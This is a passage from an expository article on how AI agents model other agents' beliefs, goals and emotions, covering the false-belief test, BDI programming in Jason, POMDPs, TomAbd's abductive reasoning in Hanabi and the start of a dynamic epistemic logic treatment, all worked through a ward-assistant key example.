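# How AI agents represent other agents' beliefs and emotions and use them in decisions

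## What it means for a program to represent another agent's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and emotions to others and use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists studied it first, in chimpanzees and small children. Computer scientists took it up because many programs have to anticipate the people or other programs they interact with. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) mentions tutoring programs that reason about a student's misconceptions, dialogue systems that work out what a user wants, driverless cars that predict other vehicles' movements, and military systems that reason about an adversary's plans. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person or a program.

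### The false-belief test and a key in a drawer

The best-known test of theory of mind in children uses two dolls. In the version that The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* describes, Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the clinician asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket. Leslie (1994) reports that children understand the story by about age four, and credits Premack and Woodruff with coining the phrase "theory of mind" in 1978.

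The test depends on Sally being wrong. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Once Anne moves it, only a child who keeps track of Sally's belief separately from the facts has a reason to say "the basket". For programs too, a false belief in this sense is a belief that an agent attributes to someone else but considers untrue.

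The following invented case closely follows the doll scenario so that very different methods can be applied to the same problem. A ward assistant program, R, works with Ana and Ben. Ana sees a key in drawer 1 and leaves. Ben moves the key to drawer 2 while R watches, and as far as R knows, nobody tells Ana. She returns, worried, to fetch the key, and R must decide whether to interrupt her. Interrupting would spare her a search in the wrong drawer, but it would also disturb her when she is already under strain, and it would gain nothing if she had already heard about the move.

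### Beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions as data

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) defines beliefs, desires and intentions by what each does in a program. Beliefs hold information about the likely state of the environment, and the program updates them after each act of sensing. They can be stored as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Desires, or goals, hold the program's objectives and their priorities. An intention is the course of action the program has currently chosen.

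Rao and Georgeff illustrate the practical reason for storing intentions separately with a system that sequences aircraft for landing. If the system recomputes the best sequence at every step, the wind may change again before it finishes, but if it follows the old sequence blindly, it may be carrying out a plan that no longer works. A stored intention lets the system continue with its plan and reconsider only when something significant has changed. A family of programming languages is based on this belief-desire-intention (BDI) design.

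Such a program represents other agents' minds as beliefs of its own. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) counts information about other agents among a program's beliefs, along with information about the environment and itself. R's belief base, the store of facts and rules it currently treats as true, might therefore contain "the key is in drawer 2", "Ana believes the key is in drawer 1", "Ana wants the key" and "Ana intends to open drawer 1". The last three describe Ana, but all four are R's beliefs, and any of them may be wrong.

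Emotion is not one of Rao and Georgeff's three components. The simplest way to add it is with a label for who has the emotion, how strong it is and usually what it is about, such as "Ana is very worried about the key." Some programs derive the label by appraisal, which means evaluating an event against Ana's goals and expectations. Either way, the label represents R's view of Ana and does not imply that R feels anything. It is also harder to check than a belief about drawers, because Ana would walk to drawer 1 in much the same way if she were in a hurry rather than worried. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Position* that, in general, an agent's actions may not be enough to determine its emotional state.

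### Beliefs about beliefs

Logicians write $B_i\,p$ for "agent $i$ believes $p$" and $B_i B_j\,p$ for "agent $i$ believes that agent $j$ believes $p$". Let $p$ be "the key is in drawer 1". R's view of the situation is then

$$B_R\,\neg p \quad\text{and}\quad B_R B_{Ana}\,p,$$

where $\neg p$ means "not $p$". Together the two formulas express a false belief: R attributes $p$ to Ana and holds $p$ to be untrue.

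The order of a theory of mind is the depth of this nesting, not counting the outermost belief, which belongs to the agent doing the modelling. A program with only $B_R\,\neg p$ has a belief about the key but none about what other agents believe. $B_R B_{Ana}\,p$ is first order. $B_R B_{Ben} B_{Ana}\,p$, "R believes that Ben believes that Ana believes the key is in drawer 1", is second order, and it could matter on the ward. If Ben realises that Ana has the wrong drawer in mind, he may well tell her himself and R can keep quiet, but he will not warn her if he assumes that she knows about the move. The notation allows any depth, though each level adds something else for R to get wrong.

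### Representing, updating and choosing

R has three separate jobs, and a program can do one well and another badly. First, R must represent Ana's state, which requires storing her beliefs separately from its own. Second, it must keep that record up to date. When Ben moves the key, R has to change its own belief about the key but not its record of Ana's. If Ana later opens drawer 1 and finds it empty, R has to change its record of her belief too. Third, R must use the record to decide whether to speak or stay silent.

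Albrecht and Stone's general definition of a model covers the first two. They define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and predicts some property of that agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. The modelling agent can then use the prediction in its planning, or pick a ready-made strategy that works against the predicted class. A chess tutor, for example, might do neither and use a model of a player only to point out weaknesses in the player's game.

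Riemer and colleagues showed that a language model can predict another player's moves well and still choose its own badly. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves when prompted to do so, but its own play was close to random. With a win worth one point and a loss worth minus one, it earned 0.97 points a round less than the best possible player, compared with a shortfall of about 1.0 for random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The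 models are old, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the gap in current ones. It does establish that a good score on the Sally-Anne question is not, by itself, evidence that a program will respond sensibly to Sally's belief.

The standard mathematical framework for keeping an estimate and acting on it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward for each action in each state, a set of observations, and the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state,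 and after each action and observation it computes a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of arriving in $s'$, the factor in front weights it by how likely the observation is in $s'$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in one of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the robot is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. A separate component, the policy, then maps the belief state to an action to maximize reward over time.

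A designer can count Ana's belief as part of the hidden state, so that one state is "key in drawer 2, Ana thinks drawer 1" and another is "key in drawer 2, Ana knows". The framework also does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. If R asks Ana what she is looking for, the question does both, because it takes a moment of her time and R learns something about her.

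### Theory or simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how people get from what someone has seen to what that person will do, which is the problem R faces with Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out the two main answers. The first, usually called Theory-Theory, holds that people rely on a largely unconscious body of psychological laws. One such law is roughly that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then other things being equal they will decide to do it. The second, Simulation Theory, holds that people need no such laws because they can use their own minds as a model of someone else's. A chess player imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what to do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. The entry illustrates the difference with a comparison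 from Stich and Nichols. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, one can reason from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model of the plane and run it.

R could work either way. A theory-based R stores rules such as "people believe a thing is where they last saw it" and "people look for a thing where they believe it is", and derives that Ana will open drawer 1. A simulating R copies its own beliefs, deletes those about what happened while Ana was away, adds her goal of getting the key, and runs its own planner on the result, which also outputs "open drawer 1".

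Rules and simulation fail in different ways. Rules have to be written or learned, and they fail in cases nobody foresaw. Simulation takes less work, but the simulator has to set aside its own knowledge and preferences. Simulation Theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others the state they would be in themselves. If R fails to delete Ben's move from its copy, it will predict that Ana goes to drawer 2, the same mistake a child makes when failing the Sally-Anne test. R's planner may also be a poor model of a worried person.

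Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is itself a way of using a theory. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind needs physics to work out what happens next, so imagining being another person should need a theory as well. The objection seems half right for a program. R can use its planner to turn any set of beliefs and goals into a plan without a theory of planners. But R needs a rule about what people learn from what they see to choose which of its own beliefs to delete, so in practice a simulating program will contain some theory.

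### An attempt at a formal definition

Until recently most researchers in the field worked without an agreed definition of machine theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes one. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible agents, $\mathcal{E}$ the possible configurations of the environment, $\mathcal{M}$ a space of models and $\mathcal{O}$ a space of "insights" about an agent, such as its intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

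$$f:\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}\to\mathcal{M},\qquad\text{where each model is itself a mapping}\qquad m:\mathcal{E}\to\mathcal{O}.$$

$f$ takes Ana and the ward as inputs and returns a model of Ana. That model takes the present scene and returns "will open drawer 1" and "worried". In a second version, $f$ takes a class of agents, so R could start with a model of ward staff and move to a model of Ana as it gathers evidence about her.

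Cuzzolin adds eight principles, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI. Several concern learning. The program should update its models continually, learn both by watching and by interacting, and look for new evidence when what it has is ambiguous. In Cuzzolin's example, a friend taps nervously on the table, out of either boredom or worry, and a few cautious questions will settle which. When the program has no evidence about an agent, it should start by simulating that agent with its own thinking, at least if the other seems similar enough, and in the long run it should combine simulation with hypothesis testing. It should also handle higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about beliefs, and produce many kinds of output, treating all of them as uncertain. Existing work falls short of these principles. Cuzzolin finds that few researchers outside reinforcement learning, in which programs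 learn from rewards, have dealt with continual updating, and that most approaches use theory or simulation but not both.

The definition is very permissive. A lookup table from scenes to predictions would satisfy it, and $m$ need not contain anything resembling a belief. The restrictions come from the principles, and much of the evidence for those principles concerns how people, especially children, come to understand others. This evidence gives good reason to try them in machines, though less reason to require them.

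Cuzzolin also disagrees with Riemer and colleagues about what the ability is for. Cuzzolin wants a program to explain behaviour as well as predict it, and faults systems that forecast a pedestrian's path but cannot give the reasons behind the forecast. Riemer and colleagues would define the ability by the problem it solves, so a program that adapts well to its partners would have it even without an explicit model of anyone's mind. One advantage of an explicit record is that R can use the single entry "Ana believes the key is in drawer 1" to work out where she will go, that an empty drawer will surprise her, and what she needs to hear. A predictor trained only on where people walk provides the first of these but may not provide the others.

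### Predicting Ana and caring about her

A prosocial stance is a lasting disposition to give weight to other agents' interests when making decisions. R can help Ana once without having this disposition, for example by telling her about drawer 2 only to get her out of the way of a delivery.

Predicting another agent accurately does not determine whether a program will help or harm that agent. In a POMDP, the reward is specified separately from the probabilities that drive the belief update, so a designer can change R's goal without changing its beliefs about Ana. With the same beliefs, a program built to steal the key would infer that her detour to drawer 1 gives it extra time. As Albrecht and Stone recount, much early work on modelling other agents came from chess and similar games, where the aim was to exploit an opponent's limitations and so do better than a program that assumes perfect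 play. Many researchers still call the whole subject "opponent modelling". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one may call it empathy when a chess player puts herself in her opponent's place, but only if the word does not imply sympathy or benevolence.

Giving weight to Ana's interests also doesn't ensure that R represents her beliefs correctly. A version of R that gives her interests great weight, but copies its own knowledge into its model of her, will say nothing as she comes in, because it predicts that she will go to drawer 2 anyway.

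## Writing other agents' beliefs and goals into an agent program

Suppose R lets Ana walk to the wrong drawer because it assumes she knows, as it does, that the key was moved. If R stores the beliefs it attributes to people as separate written statements, an engineer can read them, find the false one, `believes(ana, at(key, drawer2))`, and correct the rule that produced it. That also corrects every later case of the same kind. The best argument for explicit symbolic models of other agents is that anyone who knows the notation can read an attributed belief, check it against what happened and change it.

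In their survey *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) point out that when a logical language has an interpreter, a description of what an agent should believe and do also serves as a working prototype that developers can test early. Some of these languages also let developers prove that a program meets its specification. But they report that most of the languages at the time ran slowly, scaled badly and could not easily call outside software, so they were suitable only for simple prototypes.

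Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, makes the stronger claim that machine learning alone will not give conversational programs such as ChatGPT sophisticated social intelligence, and that they also need logic-based reasoning. The readability of symbolic models is a reason to prefer them where someone has to answer for what the program assumed about a person, but it does not establish Lorini's claim.

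A readable label can also mislead. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, sets three conditions for calling part of a machine a "belief". There must be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches ordinary usage, the part must obey the theory, and the theory must help in designing or analysing the machine. A light switch fails the last condition because we already have a simpler account of how it works, even though we can coherently describe it as an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. R's line about Ana meets this condition if R would act differently without it.

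### From AGENT-0 to Jason

Shoham proposed agent-oriented programming as a special case of object-oriented programming, in which a system's modules exchange messages. In agent-oriented programming, each module's state consists of beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and its messages are of fixed types such as informing and requesting. In one motivating example, set in a car factory, a welding robot named Calvin has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred. When Brenda asks it to commit to four special orders, it declines because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting.

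AGENT-0 was the first language of this kind, and it was deliberately simple. At fixed intervals, its interpreter reads new messages, updates beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. The programmer writes commitment rules. One of Shoham's rules amounts to "if any agent requests an action, and I believe that agent is a friend, commit to doing it". The interpreter itself checks that the program can perform the action and has not promised to refrain from it.

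Shoham's general framework allows agents to have beliefs about one another, but AGENT-0 does not. A fact in AGENT-0 is a single statement or its negation, with no "believes" inside it. This restriction keeps the program fast, because checking a new fact against the old ones takes time at most proportional to the size of the database. R could store the key's true position. A programmer could invent a label such as `ana_thinks_drawer1` for Ana's belief, but nothing in the language would connect the label to the drawer. AGENT-0 programs are also, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible". They accept any fact another agent sends and delete whatever contradicts it. If Ana told R that the key was in drawer 1, R would lose its own correct belief and could no longer notice that hers was false.

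The languages in use today descend mainly from AgentSpeak(L), which Anand Rao published in 1996. It reduces the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system, to its essentials (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020, *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*). Jason and ASTRA are later platforms that implement this abstract language. The programmer supplies beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context (what the program must believe before using it) and a body (a sequence of actions and subgoals).

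In Jason one statement can contain another, so R can hold beliefs about Ana's beliefs. The example then takes a few clauses:

```
at(key, drawer2).
wants(ana, key).
last_saw(ana, key, drawer1).

believes(Ag, at(X, P)) :- last_saw(Ag, X, P) & not told(Ag, X).

+enters(ana)
   : wants(ana, key) & at(key, P) & believes(ana, at(key, Q)) & P \== Q
   <- .send(ana, tell, at(key, P));
      +told(ana, key).
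```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The first three lines are facts. Under the rule that follows them, an agent believes an object is where the agent last saw it, unless someone has told the agent otherwise. When Ben moves the key in Ana's absence, R updates `at` but not `last_saw`, so its own belief about the key stays separate from the belief it attributes to Ana. In the plan at the end, Ana returns. If she wants the key and her belief about its location differs from R's, R tells her where it is and records that it has done so. `believes` has no built-in meaning in Jason, so its meaning comes only from the rules the programmer writes for it.

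### The BDI cycle, step by step

A BDI program runs by repeating a short cycle. When Ana comes in, R goes through these steps:

1. R compares what its sensors report with its belief base, adds or deletes beliefs to match, and records each change as an event. Ana's arrival produces the event `+enters(ana)`.
2. R takes a message from its inbox, if there is one, and processes it.
3. R selects one event to deal with.
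4. R collects the plans whose trigger matches the event and keeps those whose context is true. The plan above qualifies, with `P` standing for drawer 2 and `Q` for drawer 1.
5. R chooses one of these plans and adopts it as an intention. If the event were a subgoal of something R was already doing, the new plan would go on top of that intention instead of starting a separate one.
6. R selects one of its intentions and carries out the next step in it, here sending the message.
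7. R clears away any intention that it has finished.

R writes the note `told(ana, key)` only on a later pass, so it can respond to something more urgent in between.

Step 1 can delete beliefs about other agents' minds. In the compact algorithm that Bordini and colleagues give, the program deletes every belief that its sensors do not currently confirm. No sensor confirms what Ana last saw, so R would delete that belief at once. Jason labels each belief with its source, which may be a sensor, another agent or the program's own notes, so the program can delete only outdated sensor readings.

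Bordini and colleagues point out another weakness, which bears on the claim that such programs are easy to read. A plan triggered by an outside event has no stated goal, so only the designer knows the reason for it. R's plan has this flaw because the code doesn't record why R should tell Ana anything. They propose attaching every plan to an explicit goal and placing reactions inside the plans they serve. R's reaction to Ana's arrival would then belong to a goal such as "staff can find what they need", and R would drop the reaction when it dropped the goal.

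### Modelling how another agent reaches a decision

R's clauses describe what Ana believes and wants, but not how these lead her to act. In *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour*, Bosse, Memon and Treur (2007) give one BDI agent a model of how another agent's beliefs lead to desires, intentions and actions. They later called this design a recursive BDI model. Their example is a predator and its prey. The predator forms a desire to eat the prey if it believes the prey is alone. It forms an intention to kill the prey if it also believes the prey is not aggressive, and it attacks if it then believes the prey is not running fast.

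The prey stores this chain as beliefs about what depends on what, and uses them to work backwards from what it wants. Two of the rules are

$$\text{desire}(B,\neg X)\wedge\text{belief}(B,\text{depends\_on}(X,Y))\rightarrow\text{desire}(B,\neg Y),$$

$$\text{desire}(B,\neg X)\wedge\text{belief}(B,\text{depends\_on}(X,\neg Y))\rightarrow\text{desire}(B,Y).$$

The prey first desires that the predator not kill it. The killing depends on the predator not believing that the prey runs fast, so by the second rule the prey desires that the predator believe that it does. That belief depends on what the predator observes, so the prey desires that the predator see it running. It intends to run if the predator is far enough away, and it runs if no obstacle blocks its path. Similar chains lead it to call other animals and to behave aggressively, and for simplicity the model follows all three chains.

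R could use the same rules on the ward. It desires that Ana not open drawer 1. Whether she opens it depends on whether she believes the key is there, and her beliefs depend on what she hears, so R comes to desire that she hear about drawer 2. The same procedure would work equally well for lying. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) models deceptive agents in such a language.

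Bosse and colleagues ran the model as a simulation. When the prey has no theory of mind, the predator observes it at time 1, forms a belief, a desire and an intention, and kills it at time 5. These runs show that the rules produce the results their designers intended. They are poor evidence about real animals, or about how well the method handles error, because the prey's model of the predator copies the predator's rules exactly.

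### What a message tells each side about the other

In all of these programs someone has to put the first beliefs about other agents in place. *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018), by Panisson and colleagues, provides rules by which agents acquire them from messages. Each message changes the records of both the sender and the receiver:

| Message | The sender records | The receiver records |
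|---|---|---|
| tell $p$ | the receiver believes $p$ | the sender believes $p$, and $p$ itself with the sender as its source |
| achieve $p$ | the receiver desires $p$ | the sender desires $p$ |
| ask if $p$ | the receiver believes that the sender wants to know whether $p$ | the sender wants to know whether $p$ |

The entries are predictions, and the rules allow each one to have a label showing how certain it is. Two functions compute the predictions from what the agent already believes about the other agent, and the developer must write both functions for each application.

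These records can then appear in the context of a plan. In one of the paper's examples, a professor, John, sends his student Bob an "achieve" message about reading an article. Bob's program records that John desires this. Bob has a plan for reading articles that applies only if his supervisor wants him to read them, so the new record makes the plan usable.

Panisson and colleagues also prove that agents with theory of mind can reach a shared belief with one message, while agents without it need at least two. The proof depends on a new definition, under which an agent counts a belief as shared once it holds the belief and has recorded that the other agent holds it too. Under the rule for "tell", the sender reaches that state by sending the message. The result assumes that the agents cooperate and trust each other, and that every message arrives. On the ward, R would record that Ana now believes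 the key is in drawer 2 as soon as it had told her, so it would have no reason to repeat the message even if she was too worried to take it in.

*Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a later extension in which agents share their models of other agents and users, so that several lines of evidence can support one record. The case study is detecting stress.

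### Inferring beliefs from actions with TomAbd

Panisson and colleagues left inference from behaviour for later work, partly because behaviour is ambiguous. A door may slam because someone is angry or because a draught caught it. TomAbd, which Nieves Montes and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this problem with abduction, the inference from an observed action to the beliefs that would explain it. Given the rule that rain makes grass wet, deduction goes from rain to wet grass, while abduction goes from wet grass to rain as a possible explanation. Unlike deduction, abduction can reach a false conclusion even when the rule and the observation are true, since a sprinkler could also have wet the grass.

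TomAbd runs in Jason, and Montes and colleagues tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The team tries to build five stacks, one in each colour, each running from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of the team's information tokens to give a hint. A hint must point out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrongly played cards end the game with a score of zero.

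A hint often carries more information than its literal meaning. Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice tells Cathy that only Cathy's rightmost card is red. If Cathy assumes that Alice would give this hint only to get the card played, she can infer that it is the red 4.

To draw such conclusions, a TomAbd agent needs several kinds of clause besides its facts about the game. Clauses of the form `believes(Agent, Fact)` specify what another agent can be expected to believe, for example that Alice can see Cathy's cards. Action clauses, ordered by priority, specify what a player does in which circumstances. Other clauses list the facts that the agent may assume in an explanation, and "impossibility clauses" rule out combinations such as one card with two colours.

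When Alice announces her hint, Cathy's program first saves a copy of its own belief base. It then finds every fact that satisfies `believes(alice, Fact)` and replaces its own beliefs with the results, so that it reasons from its estimate of Alice's position. Repeating the step would give its estimate of what Alice thinks Bob believes, and so on to any depth. The method is close to Simulation Theory because the agent applies its own reasoning to someone else's beliefs.

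The program then tries to prove that Alice would give this hint. When the proof needs a missing fact, such as the rank of Cathy's card, the program assumes it if it is on the list of permitted assumptions. Each successful proof yields an explanation, which is the set of facts the program had to assume. The program removes facts that it could already derive and discards any explanation that leads to an impossibility. Then it restores Cathy's own belief base and rechecks the explanations against it, since Cathy may know things that Alice does not.

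If several explanations remain, the program can store the conclusion that at least one of them is true, and it drops that conclusion once new observations make it redundant. The decision procedure that comes with TomAbd selects an action only if it is right under every remaining possibility. Suppose Alice knows that her second card is a 3 and has worked out from a teammate's move that it is either blue or white. If the blue and white stacks are both at 2, she can play the card without knowing its colour.

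Earlier programs kept a permanent belief base for each agent they modelled. With nested beliefs, the number of belief bases grows quickly, because each chain, such as "what Ben thinks Ana believes", needs its own. In a group of five, an agent would need 4 belief bases for first-order beliefs, 16 for second-order and 64 for third-order. TomAbd builds each one only when needed. AI4Europe's *TomAbd*, the catalogue page for the released code, shows that a Jason program calls TomAbd with the acting agent, the action and the chain of observers to reason through, which is empty for first-order reasoning. The developer decides when the program makes this call.

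In Hanabi, unlike on the ward, players are never wrong about the cards they see. Suppose R missed the move and doesn't know where the key is. It sees Ana open drawer 1 and infers that she believes the key is there. If it stores this explanation as the Hanabi players do, it adopts her mistake as its own belief. Suppose instead that R has the clauses above, and that a colleague has told Ana about the move without R hearing. She walks to drawer 2. The obvious explanation is that she believes the key is there, but R's estimate of her beliefs still puts it in drawer 1. If an impossibility clause rules out a key being in two places, TomAbd's standard filter rejects this explanation, and R goes on treating her as misinformed. Developers can replace the filter, or accept explanations only from agents they trust. But they would have to program for themselves how R revises a false belief it has attributed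 to someone else, which is the ability the doll test is about.

### What TomAbd gained in Hanabi

Montes and colleagues ran 500 games for each team size from two to five, once with the abduction function on and once with it off, using the same shuffled decks both times. All players in a team were copies of the same program, which followed introductory conventions from an online community of Hanabi players and used only first-order reasoning.

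The function raised the average score by about 30% in teams of two and by almost 60% in teams of five, and the improvement was statistically significant for every team size. Teams also scored more points per hint. A player who takes hints literally needs two of them, one for colour and one for rank, to identify a card completely, which suggests a baseline of half a point per hint. Teams beat that baseline in more than three quarters of games with the function on, but fell short of it in about three quarters of games with the function off.

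Adding the explanations reduced the remaining error in the program's probabilities for a player's own cards by about 85% in teams of two and 91% in teams of five, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Explanations supplied 15 to 20% of all the information that players gained during a game, yet Montes and colleagues attribute 27 to 40% of the score to them. To get the second figure, they calculated how many points a unit of ordinary information was worth in games without abduction, applied that rate to the games with abduction, and credited the explanations with the remaining points. This assumes that ordinary information is worth the same in both kinds of game, so the figure is a rough estimate.

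Each call to the function took hundreds of milliseconds, and longer in larger teams, where players have more cards to reason about. Checking for outdated explanations took about a hundredth of that time. These speeds would be fast enough for a card game or a ward assistant, but not for a car in traffic.

TomAbd's Hanabi scores were modest, in line with other rule-based programs, which struggle to reach 20 out of 25. That probably put it about five points or more below the best program at the time, which averaged 24.6 when playing with copies of itself. Programs trained by reinforcement learning routinely reached about 23. Montes and colleagues used simple conventions on purpose and were not trying to build the strongest player.

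For judging the value of theory of mind, comparing TomAbd with other rule-based programs matters more than comparing it with a version that has abduction turned off. Conventions about hints work only if the receiver infers the intended meaning. With abduction off, TomAbd's players gave hints by convention but took them literally, which makes that version a weak baseline. A programmer could get some of the same benefit without modelling anyone's beliefs by adding a rule such as "play a card when a teammate singles it out". TomAbd's advantage is that it derives the receiver's interpretation from the sender's rule, so the programmer writes the convention only once and the two stay consistent.

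Human teammates also care about more than the score. Siu and colleagues (2021) paired people with Hanabi programs and found no significant difference in score between rule-based partners and those trained by reinforcement learning. People found the rule-based partners more reliable and predictable, and more often felt confused or frustrated by the trained ones. This supports using rule-based agents as partners for people, although TomAbd played only with copies of itself.

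### Shared strategies, missing goals and hand-written rules

The most serious limit on these results is that every player knew how the others chose their moves. Montes (2022), in *Engineering Socially-Oriented Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, states this as the approach's main assumption. All agents start with the same logical theory and have agreed on a strategy in advance. Ana and R have no such agreement. If R's only rule about drawers is that people open them to get keys, and Ana opens drawer 2 to look for a pen, R will confidently draw the wrong conclusion about the key.

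Montes's proposed next steps include teamwork without an agreed strategy. Persiani and Hellström partly address this with an algorithm for interpreting agents that a program has never met. It assumes that the stranger acts rationally, explains the stranger's behaviour through a combination of BDI models that the program already has, and infers beliefs, goals and intentions together. R could use its models of the staff it knows to interpret a new nurse, which should work as long as the nurse resembles some of them.

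The pen also exposes a gap in what TomAbd infers. It explains actions by beliefs alone, and Montes and colleagues leave desires and intentions to future work. This is an omission in one program, since abduction can recover goals too. Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer had already done this in *Programming Mental State Abduction* (2011). Each rule in their agents links a goal and a belief to a plan, and the observer searches for rules whose plan begins with the actions it has seen. R might have two such rules for Ana:

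| Goal | Belief | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| have the key | the key is in drawer 1 | open drawer 1, take the key |
| have a bandage | the bandages are in drawer 1 | open drawer 1, take a bandage |

When Ana opens drawer 1, both rules fit her action, so R has two candidate states of mind. When she takes out a bandage, only the second still fits. The method requires R to know her rules, see every action from the start, and assume that she follows one plan at a time. A nurse who interrupts one task for another several times an hour would violate the last assumption.

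The program also leaves out emotions, so R's plan is the same whether Ana is calm or close to tears, although her worry was half of the original problem. A BDI program can include emotions, and *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014) does so for simulated job interviews. Developers can replace its rules for deriving emotions with those of another theory.

Somebody has to write all the rules, which is usually the first objection from people outside the field. There are ways to reduce this work. Sindlar and colleagues translate an agent's existing plan rules into a form suitable for abduction, so for software agents nobody has to write the rules again for the observer. *Abstracting minds* (2022) groups single beliefs into norms, roles and values, and uses these as shortcuts in decisions, with examples from medicine. R could then attach a set of expectations to "nurse on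 the night shift" instead of to each person separately.

Other recent work connects symbolic records to language models and other software. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines a common vocabulary for mental states, designed around 18 questions that should be answerable from a record, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what justifies a belief, and during what period a mental state was valid. With this vocabulary, R could record that Ana's belief about drawer 1 began when she saw the key there and ended when someone told her otherwise, in a format that another hospital program could read. Zuppiroli and colleagues linked the vocabulary to a running agent platform and tested whether prompting language models with it helps the models detect contradictions and describe mental states coherently. *Don't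 Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) pairs language models with an explicit graph of what each Hanabi player knows about the cards and infers about the other players.

A shared format makes attributed beliefs easier to exchange and inspect, but a program still needs a way to work them out. The hardest rules to write in advance specify what each person learns from each event. R's rule about where people last saw things covers the case where Ana leaves the room and Ben moves the key. But if Ana watches through a glass door while Ben thinks she has gone, R needs one more clause for what Ana believes and another for what Ben believes about her.

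## Logical models of who knows what after each event

The case of Ana behind the glass door is difficult because R stores each belief it attributes as a separate statement with its own rule. With dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a logic of how knowledge and belief change, R instead keeps a single structure from which it can read what anyone believes about the key or about anyone else's beliefs, to any depth of nesting. When something happens, one operation updates the whole structure. The programmer specifies who saw the event, and the update determines what Ben thinks Ana believes.

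Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* sets two standards for a formal treatment of tests like Sally-Anne. The treatment should handle beliefs nested to any depth, and each step of the story should translate into a formal action without ingenuity or extra information. Four of the six earlier systems Bolander compares stop at first- or second-order beliefs.

### Worlds and arrows

A possible world is a complete description of the relevant facts. An epistemic model consists of a set of worlds, one of them marked as the actual world, and arrows between them for each agent. The arrow $w \to_i v$ means that if $w$ is how things are, agent $i$ considers $v$ possible. Logicians call one agent's arrows its accessibility relation. An agent believes whatever holds in every world its arrows lead to:

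$$w \models B_i\,\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w \to_i v,$$

where $w \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in $w$. To check $B_{Ben}B_{Ana}\,p$, one follows Ben's arrows from the actual world, then Ana's arrows from wherever those lead, and looks at whether $p$ holds there.

In a logic of knowledge, every world has an arrow to itself for every agent, because nobody can know something untrue. A logic of belief does not require these arrows, so Ana can be wrong if all her arrows from the actual world lead to other worlds. Bolander keeps the weaker requirement that each agent has at least one arrow from every world, because an agent with none would have contradictory beliefs.

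R risks two mistakes when it models Ana. It adopts her beliefs as its own if $B_R B_{Ana}\,\varphi \to B_R\,\varphi$ always holds, and it projects its own beliefs onto her if $B_R\,\varphi \to B_R B_{Ana}\,\varphi$ always holds. Bolander shows that an agent that obeys either principle cannot consistently attribute a false belief to anyone.

### The key, worked through

The model starts with one world, $w$, where $p$ ("the key is in drawer 1") is true. Ana, Ben and R each have an arrow from $w$ to itself, so all three believe $p$, believe that the others believe it, and so on.

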